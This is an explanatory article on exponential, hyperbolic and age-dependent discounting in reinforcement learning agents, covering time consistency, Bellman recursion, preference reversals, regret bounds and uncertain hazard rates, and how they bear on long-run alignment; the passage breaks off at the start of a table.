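# Hyperbolic and declining discounting in reinforcement learning agents, and what it means for long-run alignment

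## What discounting does in reinforcement learning, and how it can change with time

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The program is called the agent, and it acts on an environment, such as a video game, a warehouse or a simulated stock market. At every time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a new observation and a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent may meet. Training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the agent's whole run, which often means passing up immediate reward. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a diner who chooses pizza or pasta every evening. The diner prefers pizza but dislikes eating the same dish twice in a row,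 so tonight's choice changes how much each dish is worth tomorrow.

An agent that maximizes reward needs a way to compare a reward today with the same reward a thousand steps later. Its discount function provides this by weighting each reward according to when it arrives. In nearly all working systems, the weight shrinks by the same factor at every step. A smaller body of research, with roots in 1950s economics, covers agents whose discount rate falls, either for rewards further in the future or as the agent gets older. Whether such an agent would serve people's interests over years and generations is still an open question.

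### The return and the reasons for discounting

What the agent maximises is the return, the weighted sum of all its rewards from now on. With r₀ for the reward due now, r₁ for the reward one step away and so on, the standard form is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, normally lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is three steps away counts for 7.29. An agent with γ close to zero is short-sighted, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, while γ close to one gives later rewards nearly their full weight.

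The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the formula in 1937. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) point out that Samuelson himself stressed how arbitrary the formula's assumptions were. Engineers have kept using it for three largely unrelated reasons.

If a task never ends, undiscounted rewards can add up to infinity. An agent that earns 1 at every step forever would then have the same infinite return as an agent that earns 2, so their returns could not be used to rank them. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) shows that when γ is below 1, a constant reward R gives a finite return. The return is a geometric series that sums to R/(1−γ), so at γ = 0.99 the two agents score 100 and 200. A γ below 1 also makes the standard solution methods converge. These methods use the Bellman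 recursion, which sets the value of a situation equal to the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next situation. When γ is below 1, each pass through the recursion shrinks the largest error in the estimated values.

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) adds a case where the sum is finite but an undiscounted agent still chooses badly. The agent receives no reward until it first switches to a particular action, and switching at step k gives it a single reward of (k−1)/k. Waiting one more step always increases this reward slightly, so an immortal agent that does not discount waits forever and receives nothing. With γ = 0.95, the agent does best to switch at step 5. A task with a definite end, such as a single game of chess, raises neither problem, so γ can be 1.

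Another reason to discount is that the agent may not survive to collect future rewards. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), a survey, interprets 1−γ as the chance at each step that the agent "dies" and earns nothing more. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) expresses the same idea through the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time of losing a future reward. If the hazard rate is a known constant λ, the agent survives t steps with probability e^(−λt), which equals γ^t when γ = e^(−λ). Under this interpretation, the discount factor is a belief about the environment, and it can be false. For example, γ = 0.99 is correct only if the agent has about a 1% chance of dying at each step.

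The remaining reason for discounting is that it stabilises learning. A deep reinforcement learning agent estimates values with a neural network and corrects each estimate against a target that contains γ times the network's own estimate for the next situation. Errors in one estimate therefore carry over into the estimates for earlier situations, and a γ close to 1 barely reduces them. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, note that the variance of these corrections grows sharply as γ nears 1, which makes training unstable and convergence slow. Practitioners often pick a lower γ than the task calls for, and the thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that this stabilises training even when the objective includes no discounting. An engineer who lowers γ for this reason also reduces how far ahead the agent will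 care about rewards, perhaps without intending to.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic weights

Call the weight of a reward t steps away d(t). Exponential discounting, also called geometric, sets

d(t) = γ^t.

Hyperbolic discounting sets

d(t) = 1/(1+kt),

where a larger k means more impatience. Experimenters have fitted curves of this shape to the choices of humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons, as Fedus and colleagues recount, though they add that the fit is in dispute. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a compromise that the economist David Laibson introduced:

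d(0) = 1, and d(t) = βδ^t for every t from 1 onwards,

with β and δ both between 0 and 1. The factor β is a single penalty on everything that is not immediate; after that, the weights fall exponentially at rate δ. As *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) explains, this form captures the pull of the present while keeping the mathematics tractable.

The three are easiest to compare by the one-step factor d(t+1)/d(t), the fraction of a reward's weight that remains after one more step of delay. For exponential discounting, this factor is γ at every delay. For quasi-hyperbolic discounting, it is βδ at the first step and δ at every later step. For hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the case Moghimi and colleagues use, it is (1+t)/(2+t), which rises from 1/2 at delay 0 to 10/11 at delay 9. One more step of delay therefore halves the value of an immediate reward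 but reduces the value of a reward nine steps away by only about a tenth.

| Delay t | Hyperbolic weight, k = 1 | Its one-step factor | Exponential weight, γ = 0.8 | Its one-step factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1/2 | 1.000 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 2/3 | 0.800 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 4/5 | 0.512 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.100 | 10/11 | 0.134 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 0.077 | 13/14 | 0.069 | 0.8 |

The hyperbolic agent in the table is more impatient than the exponential agent over short delays and more patient over long ones. From delay 4 on, it discounts each extra step less than the exponential agent does, and from delay 12 on, its weights are also higher.

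The shape of the discount curve can change what an agent does even when it makes only one decision. Moghimi and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent commits to one of several goals at different distances. A near goal gives an average reward of 20, discounted for a delay of 1, and a farther goal gives an average reward of 35, discounted for a delay of 3. With exponential discounting and γ = 0.8, the near goal is worth 16 and the farther one 17.92, so the agent chooses the farther goal. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the near goal is worth 10 and the farther one 8.75, so it chooses the near goal.

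Hyperbolic weights also break the Bellman recursion. The recursion works for an exponential agent because tomorrow the agent will give future rewards the same relative weights as it does today. A hyperbolic agent today weights the rewards from tomorrow onward at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Tomorrow it will weight those same rewards at 1, 1/2, 1/3. These proportions differ, so the agent cannot calculate today's value of those rewards by multiplying tomorrow's value by one number. Ko and Huh (2026) call this breakdown structural in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*. In their analysis, standard dynamic programming needs weights that multiply from step to step and a rule that stays the same over time, and only exponential discounting offers both.

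### Monday and Tuesday

That mismatch of proportions can make an agent change its mind. Miller and Yampolskiy give an example with the hyperbolic weight 1/(1+t), where t counts days. On Monday the agent learns that on Tuesday it will have to choose between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday.

On Monday the 16 is one day away and the 30 is two days away. Their values are 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, so the agent intends to wait for the 30. On Tuesday the 16 is available immediately and is worth 16, while the 30 is one day away and is worth 30/2 = 15, so the agent takes the 16. The payments have not changed, and the agent has learned nothing new. This switch from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one as both draw near is called a preference reversal. Lattimore and Hutter cite a similar finding about people, many of whom prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days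 but, a month later, prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

An exponential agent cannot reverse its preference this way. On Monday it compares 16γ with 30γ², and on Tuesday it compares 16 with 30γ. Dividing the Monday figures by γ gives the Tuesday figures, so on both days it prefers to wait if γ exceeds 8/15 and otherwise takes the 16. But the quasi-hyperbolic agent reverses much as the hyperbolic one does. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, it values the two payments at 7.2 and 12.15 on Monday, then at 16 and 13.5 on Tuesday.

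An agent is time-consistent when a plan that is best now is still best under the discount weights the agent uses when the time comes to carry it out. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that, among discount functions that depend on delay alone, only the exponential guarantees this.

An inconsistent agent's behavior depends on whether it foresees its own later choices and whether it can commit to a plan. Under a naive policy, the agent follows whichever plan looks best at each step and wrongly believes it will stick to it. A precommitted policy is the plan that is best under the first step's discount weights, followed without revision. An equilibrium policy, which some authors call sophisticated, is a plan from which the agent gains nothing by deviating at any step, given what it will do at the other steps. In the example, precommitment yields 30. The naive and equilibrium agents both get 16 because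 no action on Monday can restrict Tuesday's choice. They differ only in that the naive agent does not expect this result.

### Three things that can decline

Writers use "declining" or "decreasing" discounting to describe changes that work in quite different ways, so an argument about one may not apply to the others.

In the Monday example, the discount rate falls with delay. The weights depend only on how far a reward is from now, and the agent resets them at every step so that an immediate reward always has weight 1. Some papers call such weights "sliding". The agent is as impatient about the next day on Tuesday as it was on Monday, so it does not become more patient as it ages. It is patient about trade-offs only while they are distant, and becomes impatient when they come close.

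The discount rate can also fall as the agent ages. Here the designer fixes one weight for each calendar step and never resets it. If the agent in the example kept Monday's weights of 1/2 for Tuesday and 1/3 for Wednesday, on Tuesday it would still value the payments at 8 and 10, and it would wait. Hutter studies date-based weights of this kind, such as 1/(k(k+1)) for the reward at step k. At step 1, the next step's reward has a third of the weight of the present one. At step 100 the ratio is 100/102, about 0.98, so the agent has become far more patient even though its weights never changed. Hutter finds a similar pattern plausible in humans, since people of age k seldom plan for much more than the next k years. Discounting that depends on age can still be inconsistent, however. If an agent discounts exponentially from the present moment and someone raises its γ as it ages, it can overturn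 its own earlier plans. Hutter remarks that γ cannot be adapted with age in a consistent way.

Finally, engineers raise γ during training as a matter of technique. François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with the deep Q-network, an agent that learns Atari games from the pixels on the screen. After every 250,000 steps they applied the rule

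new γ = 1 − 0.98 × (1 − old γ),

which closes 2% of the remaining gap to 1. Since γ reached 0.99 at 20 million steps, it must have started near 0.95. The idea was to let the network learn short-range consequences while errors were still cheap, and to extend its reach afterwards. Compared with a constant γ of 0.99, learning was faster in four of five games and about the same in the fifth. On Q-bert the average score after 20 million steps rose from 7,960 to 13,031. The gain on Seaquest, from 4,072 to 6,095, is less solid: two of the five runs scored above 11,000 and the other three stayed near 2,600, below the average with constant γ. When François-Lavet and colleagues let γ climb past 0.99 with no other precaution, the network badly overestimated its prospects and scores collapsed.

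The technique was still in use in 2023, when *Bigger, Better, Faster* described an Atari agent whose γ rises from 0.97 to 0.997 during training. The schedule is a way of reaching a good policy, and at any moment the learning target still uses ordinary exponential discounting. Results like those on Q-bert are evidence about how networks learn. They do not support the claim that an agent in use should grow more patient, and they do not bear on hyperbolic weights.

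### How far ahead an agent looks

The discount functions above never reach zero at any finite delay, so they set no sharp limit on how far ahead an agent looks. The usual substitute is the effective horizon, which Hutter defines as the number of steps ahead within which half of the agent's total remaining weight lies. For exponential discounting, this is ln 2 / ln(1/γ), rounded up, whatever the agent's age. That gives 14 steps for γ = 0.95, 69 for γ = 0.99 and 231 for γ = 0.997. With the date-based weights 1/(k(k+1)), by contrast, the effective horizon at step k is k, so an agent that has run for a thousand steps looks about a thousand steps ahead.

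Measuring the horizon by half the weight is a loose convention. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead defines a horizon that covers all but a share ε of the weight, where ε can be arbitrarily small. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the horizon is 90 steps instead of 14. Under exponential discounting, the horizon stays bounded for any choice of ε. This is a limitation because, as Hutter notes, for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but far from enough for chess.

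Delay-based hyperbolic weights have no effective horizon because their sum is infinite. The exponential weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), but with k = 1 the hyperbolic weights form the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …. Its terms can be grouped as 1/3 + 1/4, then 1/5 to 1/8, then 1/9 to 1/16, and so on, and each group adds up to more than 1/2. There are infinitely many groups, so the sum grows without limit, and the same holds for any other k. The sum grows slowly, so this is easy to overlook in a simulation, where the apparent horizon depends entirely on how many steps are counted. If the series is cut off after 100 steps, half of the weight lies in the first 8. If it is cut off after a million, half lies in roughly the first 750.

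In an endless task, hyperbolic discounting can therefore give an infinite return, which discounting was meant to prevent. Steady rewards of 1 and 2 per step, for example, both have infinite hyperbolic value. Lattimore and Hutter describe two solutions. One is to raise the denominator to a power β slightly above 1 (a different parameter from Laibson's β), giving 1/(1+kt)^β, which has a finite sum. The other is to allow only environments in which the rewards still to come eventually shrink to zero. Moghimi and colleagues start by assuming instead that the task ends at a known step. Quasi-hyperbolic weights avoid the problem because, with Laibson's β, they sum to 1 + βδ/(1−δ) whenever δ is below 1.

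### What long-run alignment asks

A principal is a person or group whose interests an agent is meant to serve. Long-run alignment is the degree to which the agent's choices serve its principals over years or generations, and not only at the next feedback. One way the discount function affects this is by setting how much weight the agent gives to distant harms. If one step is a day and γ = 0.99, a harm ten years away has less than a thousand-trillionth of the weight of the same harm today. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.01 also discounts the first day by about 1%, but it gives the harm ten years away a weight of about 0.027.

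An agent may value a distant benefit highly and still abandon it when a nearer reward comes within reach. Miller and Yampolskiy observe that an AGI with such time-inconsistent preferences would not even be aligned with its own future self, and they urge programmers who have the choice to avoid them. Patience can also do damage if the rewards misstate what the principals want, because a far-sighted agent will pursue the wrong thing more persistently than a myopic one, which gives almost no weight to anything beyond a short time.

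These difficulties have led to four views on how an agent should discount. The first is that it should be time-consistent, so that it keeps to its plans. The second is that it should use hyperbolic weights if it does not know how large the risks to its future rewards are. The third is that it should grow more patient with age, and the fourth is that it should stay short-sighted as a safety measure. Some of these views are compatible. Date-based weights can make an agent both time-consistent and increasingly patient, but delay-based hyperbolic weights rule out time consistency.

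## The case for time-consistent discounting

The constant discount rate entered economics as a convenience. Paul Samuelson's 1937 paper aimed to measure how much satisfaction people get from income, and *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) argues that discounting was only a step in Samuelson's method. Samuelson imagined a person who spreads a sum of money over a period to maximise total discounted satisfaction, and he inferred the person's satisfaction from the pattern of spending. He assumed a constant rate for simplicity, and he called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise such a total at all. But he also noted that, with a constant rate, someone who discounts afresh from each new moment will still spend as he would have planned at the start of the period.

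Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a consumer whose discount rate is not constant. The consumer has a fixed stock of goods to use up by a certain date. He chooses the best plan for doing so but may revise it at any time. Strotz found that the consumer will generally abandon the plan, even if his tastes and means turn out exactly as expected, because the weight he gives a pleasure depends on how far away it is. Strotz might give extra weight to drinking champagne on 26 September because that is his birthday, and this weight stays the same as the day approaches. But if he discounts the champagne for being remote, its weight rises as the day draws near, and his plan can change.

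The best plan depends on the relative weights of the dates. The consumer will keep to the plan only if the relative weight of any two dates stays the same as time passes. In Strotz's example, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 has to be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. Exponential discounting with γ = 0.9 meets this condition, which Strotz called the "harmony case", because 1958 counts for 0.9 times as much as 1957 in both years. With hyperbolic weights and k = 1, 1958 counts for two thirds as much as 1957 when seen from 1956, but only half as much once 1957 arrives. A consumer who meant to save for 1958 then spends more in 1957 than planned.

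Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person whose preferences conflict over time, as long as the person takes the conflict into account. His result alone therefore doesn't justify building only time-consistent agents. Justifying that also requires a reason to think that an agent that abandons its plans will do badly by a standard the agent itself could not dismiss as an earlier preference.

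### The condition for consistency

Strotz assumed that weights depend on delay alone. Lattimore and Hutter dropped this assumption and let the agent use a new list of weights at every step of its life. Write d_k(t) for the weight that the agent, at step k, gives to a reward arriving at step t. They proved that the agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number α_k such that

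d_k(t) = α_k · d_1(t) for every t from k onwards.

In words, the weights at any later step must be the first step's weights, all multiplied by the same number.

This is enough because multiplying all the weights by one positive number multiplies the value of every policy by that number. The ranking of the policies does not change, so the plan that was best at step 1 is still best.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that a time-consistent agent must keep the relative weights of future steps fixed. They use very simple environments, in which the agent can have a reward r at step s or a reward r′ at a later step t, and nothing else. If r · d_1(s) = r′ · d_1(t), the agent is indifferent between the two rewards at step 1. If it weights s and t in a different proportion at step k, it then strictly prefers one of the rewards. When the other reward is raised by a tiny amount, the agent plans at step 1 to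 take that one, but at step k it still prefers the alternative and drops the plan. A consistent agent must therefore weight s and t in the same proportion at step k as at step 1. The same holds for every pair of steps still to come, so d_k(t) = α_k · d_1(t) with a single factor α_k for all of them. A step that had zero weight at step 1 must also keep zero weight.

The argument can also be used to find preference reversals. In the Monday and Tuesday example, the hyperbolic agent is indifferent on Monday when the later payment is 1.5 times the sooner one, and on Tuesday when it is twice the sooner one. Any ratio between 1.5 and 2 produces a reversal, including the 1.875 ratio of the example's payments, 16 and 30.

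Strotz's result now follows in a few lines, which Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, set out. Let the weights depend only on delay, with d(n) for a reward n steps away. A reward that is n steps away at step 2 was n + 1 steps away at step 1, so the condition becomes

d(n) = α · d(n+1) for every n, with the same α each time.

Each extra step of delay multiplies the weight by 1/α. If we let γ = 1/α, then d(n) = d(0) · γ^n, which is exponential discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) states the same result in terms of preferences between whole sequences of rewards.

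The condition also rules out some schemes close to exponential discounting. Quasi-hyperbolic weights fail only because the factor for the first step is βδ instead of δ. An agent that discounts exponentially from the present but raises its γ as it ages also fails, since multiplying by a constant cannot turn, for example, the powers of 0.9 into the powers of 0.95. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* describes such an agent as pursuing a different objective at each time step. Date-based weights always meet the condition because the agent never resets them, so every α_k is 1. They include power-law weights, under which an agent grows more patient with age.

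### An agent that waits forever

Lattimore and Hutter argue that inconsistency can be ruinous, using an environment with one payment that grows while the agent waits. An agent that leaves at step n receives n/(n+1), so the payment is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and 3/4 at step 3. The agent earns nothing more after leaving, and if it never leaves it earns nothing at all.

An agent with a two-step window gives full weight to rewards at the present step and the next one, and none to later ones. At step 1 it compares a reward of 1/2 for leaving now with 2/3 for leaving at the next step, so it waits, intending to leave at step 2. At step 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. Because the next reward is always larger and still inside the window, the agent always intends to leave one step later, never does, and earns zero.

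This objection is much stronger than the example of the saver who changes his mind. One could defend the saver's reversals by saying that his later self has as much authority as his earlier one. Here the outcome satisfies none of the agent's selves, because the agent never leaves even though at every step it ranks leaving immediately above never leaving, by the weights it holds at that step.

An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 values leaving at steps 1 to 4 at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583, and the values keep falling after that. It therefore plans to wait two steps and leave at step 3 with a reward of 3/4. At step 2, it values leaving at steps 2 to 4 at 0.667, 0.675 and 0.648. These are the old values divided by 0.9, so their order is unchanged and the agent follows its plan.

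The endless wait in the example comes from the window, which moves forward with the agent and ignores any delay inside it, so the example is not a case against hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic agent does discount for that delay. Waiting from step n to step n+1 multiplies the payment by 1 + 1/(n(n+2)), while one step of delay divides its value by 1 + k. The agent therefore leaves as soon as 1/(n(n+2)) is no larger than k, since once waiting one more step is not worthwhile, waiting longer is not either. With k = 0.1 it leaves at step 3, just as the exponential agent does. With k = 0.001 it initially plans to leave at step 32 but leaves at step 31, which reduces its payment by less than 0.001.

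Moving windows are common, since many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter concede that serious trouble in such programs seems rare, presumably because few games have a reward structure like this one. Under their condition, a discount function is inconsistent if the agent drops its plan in even one environment. The theorem does not address how often an agent would meet such an environment in use.

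### The cost of small inconsistencies

No computer stores weights exactly, so a designer needs to know whether an agent that is almost consistent behaves almost as well. Lattimore and Hutter answer with a bound on regret. Regret here means the shortfall between what the agent earns and what the best plan from step 1 would have earned, with both measured by the weights of step 1. Let D(j,k) be the total difference between the weights the agent uses at steps j and k, added up over all rewards that are still to come at both. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, then

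regret ≤ ε + D(1,t) + D(1,2) + D(2,3) + … + D(t−1,t),

where t is the step by which the best plan has no more than ε of expected value left to collect.

Rounding errors are harmless by this measure. If t is 1,000 and any two of the agent's lists of weights differ by at most a billionth in total, the regret is at most a millionth plus ε.

The bound also explains why a long search window causes little loss, while the loss from a short one can be severe. A planner that uses exponential weights but ignores everything beyond a fixed depth is inconsistent, because the cutoff moves forward at each step. With γ = 0.9 and a depth of 100 steps, the terms of the bound add up to about 0.0005, compared with a maximum possible return of 10. With a depth of two steps, they add up to about 3.1. This bound rules nothing out, because the agent could never lose more than 1.9 as measured by its step-1 weights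 of 1 and 0.9.

This result cannot be improved much. Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment in which any two lists of weights differ by only a small amount δ, yet the regret comes close to t times δ. Small disagreements can therefore accumulate over a long life. For the same guarantee, an agent meant to run for a million steps needs weights a thousand times more exact than one meant to run for a thousand.

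### Why a constant γ makes planning easier

A practical argument for exponential discounting is that it lets a designer compute the best policy with the Bellman recursion. With the choice of action written out, the recursion is

V(s) = the largest value, over all actions, of r + γV(s′),

where s is the present situation, r the immediate reward and s′ the situation that follows. A planner starts with guesses for V and applies the recursion to them again and again.

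This converges because each pass shrinks the gap between any two sets of guesses. If the two sets differ by at most Δ in any situation, then after one pass their results for each action differ by at most γΔ, since both use the same rewards and the same next situations. The largest results over all actions therefore also differ by at most γΔ. The same bound holds when the next situation is random, because the planner takes an average, and the average gap is no bigger than the biggest gap. An operation that shrinks gaps this way is called a contraction. It leaves exactly one set of values unchanged, and every starting guess converges to that set. With γ = 0.99, 459 passes reduce any initial error to below 1% of its size.

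This argument does not apply to hyperbolic weights, because the recursion fails. Suppose k = 1 and an agent can receive a reward of 1 tomorrow or a reward of 2 the day after. Today it values them at 1/2 and 2/3, but tomorrow it will value both at 1. Since two rewards with the same value tomorrow can have different values today, no formula can recover today's values from tomorrow's alone.

A designer can still use a Bellman recursion with hyperbolic discounting by keeping the first step's weights throughout. These weights multiply from one date to the next, a property Ko and Huh identify as necessary for the recursion. But the factor now depends on the date and rises towards 1. Because no constant below 1 bounds it at every date, the convergence argument for constant γ does not carry over, and in an endless task the values may be infinite. If the task ends at a known step, the planner can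 work backwards from the end to find the precommitted policy. Moghimi and colleagues stress that this policy must specify actions by date as well as by situation. An agent that resets its weights at every step will not follow it.

Other kinds of discounting can still be computed. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives an equation for general discount functions in continuous time, modelled on the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous counterpart of the Bellman recursion. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* reviews work showing that the standard methods still converge, under a suitable condition, when γ varies with the agent's situation. Better algorithms can therefore weaken the computational argument, which is about convenience, but not the argument from the endless wait.

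### A simulated planner

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tried several discount functions on a simulated agent. The agent knows its environment completely, so its mistakes cannot come from ignorance. It plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones.

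At any step the agent can collect a reward of 4, which also sends it back to the start, or it can take another action six times in a row, earning nothing for the first five and 1,000 for the sixth. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earns 792, and always taking the long path earns 33,000. At each step, Lamont and colleagues checked whether the agent's action matched the plan it had made one step before.

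| Discounting | Behavior | Total reward | Broken plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ up to 0.4 | Always takes the small reward | 792 | 0 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | Switches erratically between the two | Not given | 0 |
| Exponential, γ from 0.6 | Always takes the long path | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, k below 1.8 | Always takes the long path | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1.8 | Always takes the small reward, always plans to start the long path next | 792 | 200 |
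| Hyperbolic, k above 1.8 | Always takes the small reward | 792 | 0 |
| Power-law by date, 1/t^1.01 | Small reward for about 100 steps, then a mixture, then only the long path | 15,412 | 0 |

A larger k means more impatience, so the longer version of the paper has the hyperbolic results above and below 1.8 reversed. The conference abstract has them right.

At k = 1.8, the hyperbolic agent planned at each of the 200 steps to take the reward of 4 once more and then set off for the 1,000. After each small reward it was back at the start and made the same plan again. This is the same endless postponement that occurred with the two-step window. Of the eleven values of k from 1.0 to 3.0, 1.8 was the only one at which the hyperbolic agent broke a plan.

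The mechanism is sound, but the thresholds are doubtful. Under the stated weights with k = 1.8, the reward of 1,000, five steps away, is worth 100 to an agent that sets off now. Taking 4 first and then setting off is worth 4 + 84.7, or 88.7, so a planner that calculated exactly would set off at once. Postponing becomes better only when k exceeds about 8. At k = 10, for instance, setting off now is worth 19.6 and postponing by one step is worth 20.4, so an exact planner would procrastinate forever.

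The power-law agent's discount weights also fail to explain its hundred short-sighted steps. At step 1, the reward of 1,000 due at step 6 is worth about 164, far more than the agent could gain by waiting. The approximate search may be responsible. Lamont and colleagues suspect that search errors caused the erratic behavior at γ = 0.5, and for the power-law agent they had to use ten times as many samples and a shallower search. Their simulation illustrates how a hyperbolic agent can postpone a large reward forever, but it is poor evidence about how impatient the agent has to be to do so, or how soon a power-law agent becomes patient.

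### How patient a consistent agent should be

Time consistency requires an agent to keep the relative weights it first gave to future rewards, but it doesn't restrict what those first weights are. An exponential agent with γ = 0.01 is as consistent as one with γ = 0.999. An agent that does not discount is also consistent, as is one with a fixed lifetime, which gives full weight to every reward up to a known last step and none to later rewards. These agents behave very differently in Lattimore and Hutter's waiting environment.

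| Discounting | Time-consistent? | Leaves at step | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step window | No | Never | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | No | 3 | 0.75 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | Yes | 3 | 0.75 |
| Fixed lifetime of 10 steps | Yes | 10 | 0.909 |
| None | Yes | Never | 0 |

Time consistency alone does not prevent an agent from waiting forever. The undiscounted agent is time-consistent, but it never leaves, for the same reason as in Hutter's example of the single growing reward, so it has no best plan to follow. Lattimore and Hutter exclude this case by assuming that the rewards still available shrink towards zero, which also keeps hyperbolic returns finite.

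A fixed lifetime is more worrying for long-run alignment. An agent with a lifetime of ten years gives no weight to a harm in the eleventh year, and it will be just as indifferent in year nine, when the harm is close. Its principals can rely on it to carry out its plans, which is an advantage if they have reviewed and approved those plans, but a disadvantage if the plans neglect something important.

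People can also come to regret a plan they followed. *Dynamic Consistency and Regret* (2016) models a person who makes a saving plan and sticks to it, but who also cares about past satisfaction, though at a discount. In the version its authors prefer, the person reaches retirement at 65 wishing he had saved about three times as much. Time consistency concerns only the choices that remain open, so it does not rule out this kind of regret.

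Strotz asked which constant rate people should learn to discount at, if they ought to learn one. One candidate is the rate that matches a person's impatience at the present moment, but he saw no obvious reason why that should be the right one. For a hyperbolic agent with k = 0.01 per day, matching its present impatience gives a daily γ of about 0.99. Making the agent consistent in this way would stop it from abandoning its plans, but it would then give almost no weight to a harm ten years away, unlike the hyperbolic agent.

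## The case for hyperbolic discounting when risks are unknown

A known, constant hazard rate λ justifies exponential discounting, but an agent rarely knows λ. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the examples of a lender whose debtor may default and an animal whose food store a rival may raid.

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that an agent can be right to discount hyperbolically if the hazard rate is constant but unknown. The discounting then reflects reasonable uncertainty about the hazard rate rather than weak will. The result is sound, but it supports discount weights that the agent fixes for each date, not weights that it resets at every step, which causes preference reversals.

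### From an unknown hazard to a hyperbola

Suppose a reward has either a 50% or a 99% chance of surviving each day, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. The agent then gives the reward a 74.5% chance of lasting one day. If the reward is still there after ten days, its daily chance of surviving is almost certainly 99%, so the agent gives it about a 98.9% chance of lasting an eleventh. The agent therefore discounts each extra day of delay less than the one before, even though neither possible survival chance changes over time.

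Sozou's result comes from spreading the agent's belief over every possible hazard. Let the belief have the density

p(λ) = (1/k) · e^(−λ/k),

an exponential distribution with mean k. Small hazards are the most likely, and large ones are possible but rare. To find the chance S(t) that the reward survives for t days, the agent averages e^(−λt), the chance of survival under a known hazard, over this belief, as Fedus and colleagues set out:

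S(t) = ∫ (1/k) · e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) · 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt),

with the integral running from zero to infinity. This is the hyperbolic discount function, and k now has a meaning: it is the hazard rate the agent expects at the start.

Replacing the uncertain hazard with its average can be a serious mistake. If the hazard averages 1% a day, a reward 100 days away has a weight of 0.37 under the exponential formula and 0.5 under the hyperbolic one. At 1,000 days the weights are about 0.00005 and 0.09, so the hyperbolic weight is about 2,000 times larger. Almost all of that weight comes from the possibility that the hazard is much lower than average.

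The exact hyperbola depends on the exponential prior, the belief the agent starts with. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, use a broader family, the gamma distributions, which have a shape parameter n as well as a mean k. The survival probability is then

S(t) = (1 + kt/n)^(−n).

Setting n = 1 gives Sozou's hyperbola. A larger n means the agent is more certain of the hazard, and as n grows without limit the formula approaches e^(−kt), which is exponential discounting.

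With n = 1, steady rewards in an endless task have infinite total value even after discounting, but *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* proves that bounded rewards have finite total value for any n above 1. Sozou's prior makes hazards near zero likely enough that the agent's expected lifetime is infinite, even though an agent with a positive hazard is certain to die eventually.

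### Updating on survival

An agent that has survived s days has learned something about its hazard. Survival was more likely if the hazard was low, so by Bayes' rule the agent should multiply its original belief by e^(−λs), the chance of surviving that long. The new belief is proportional to e^(−λ(1/k + s)). This is again an exponential distribution, but its mean has fallen from k to

k/(1 + ks).

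The weight of a reward t days further on is therefore

1/(1 + kt/(1 + ks)) = (1 + ks)/(1 + k(s + t)).

The right-hand side is the weight the agent gave that date at the start, multiplied by 1 + ks. This multiplier is the same for every future date, so the weights meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency, and updating on survival is equivalent to fixing hyperbolic weights by date.

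In the Monday and Tuesday example, k was 1. An agent that survives to Tuesday should lower k to 1/2, because surviving a day is evidence that the risk is lower than it had assumed. The 30 due on Wednesday is then worth 30/(1 + 1/2) = 20, which is more than the 16 available immediately, so the agent waits as it planned. Both values have doubled since Monday, when they were 10 and 8. The agent that reversed its preference ignored this evidence and used k = 1 again on Tuesday.

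The gap between updating and resetting widens as the agent ages. The table shows how much an agent that starts with k = 1 must receive tomorrow to give up 16 today.

| Days survived | Updated k | Needed tomorrow, if the agent updates | Needed tomorrow, if it resets |
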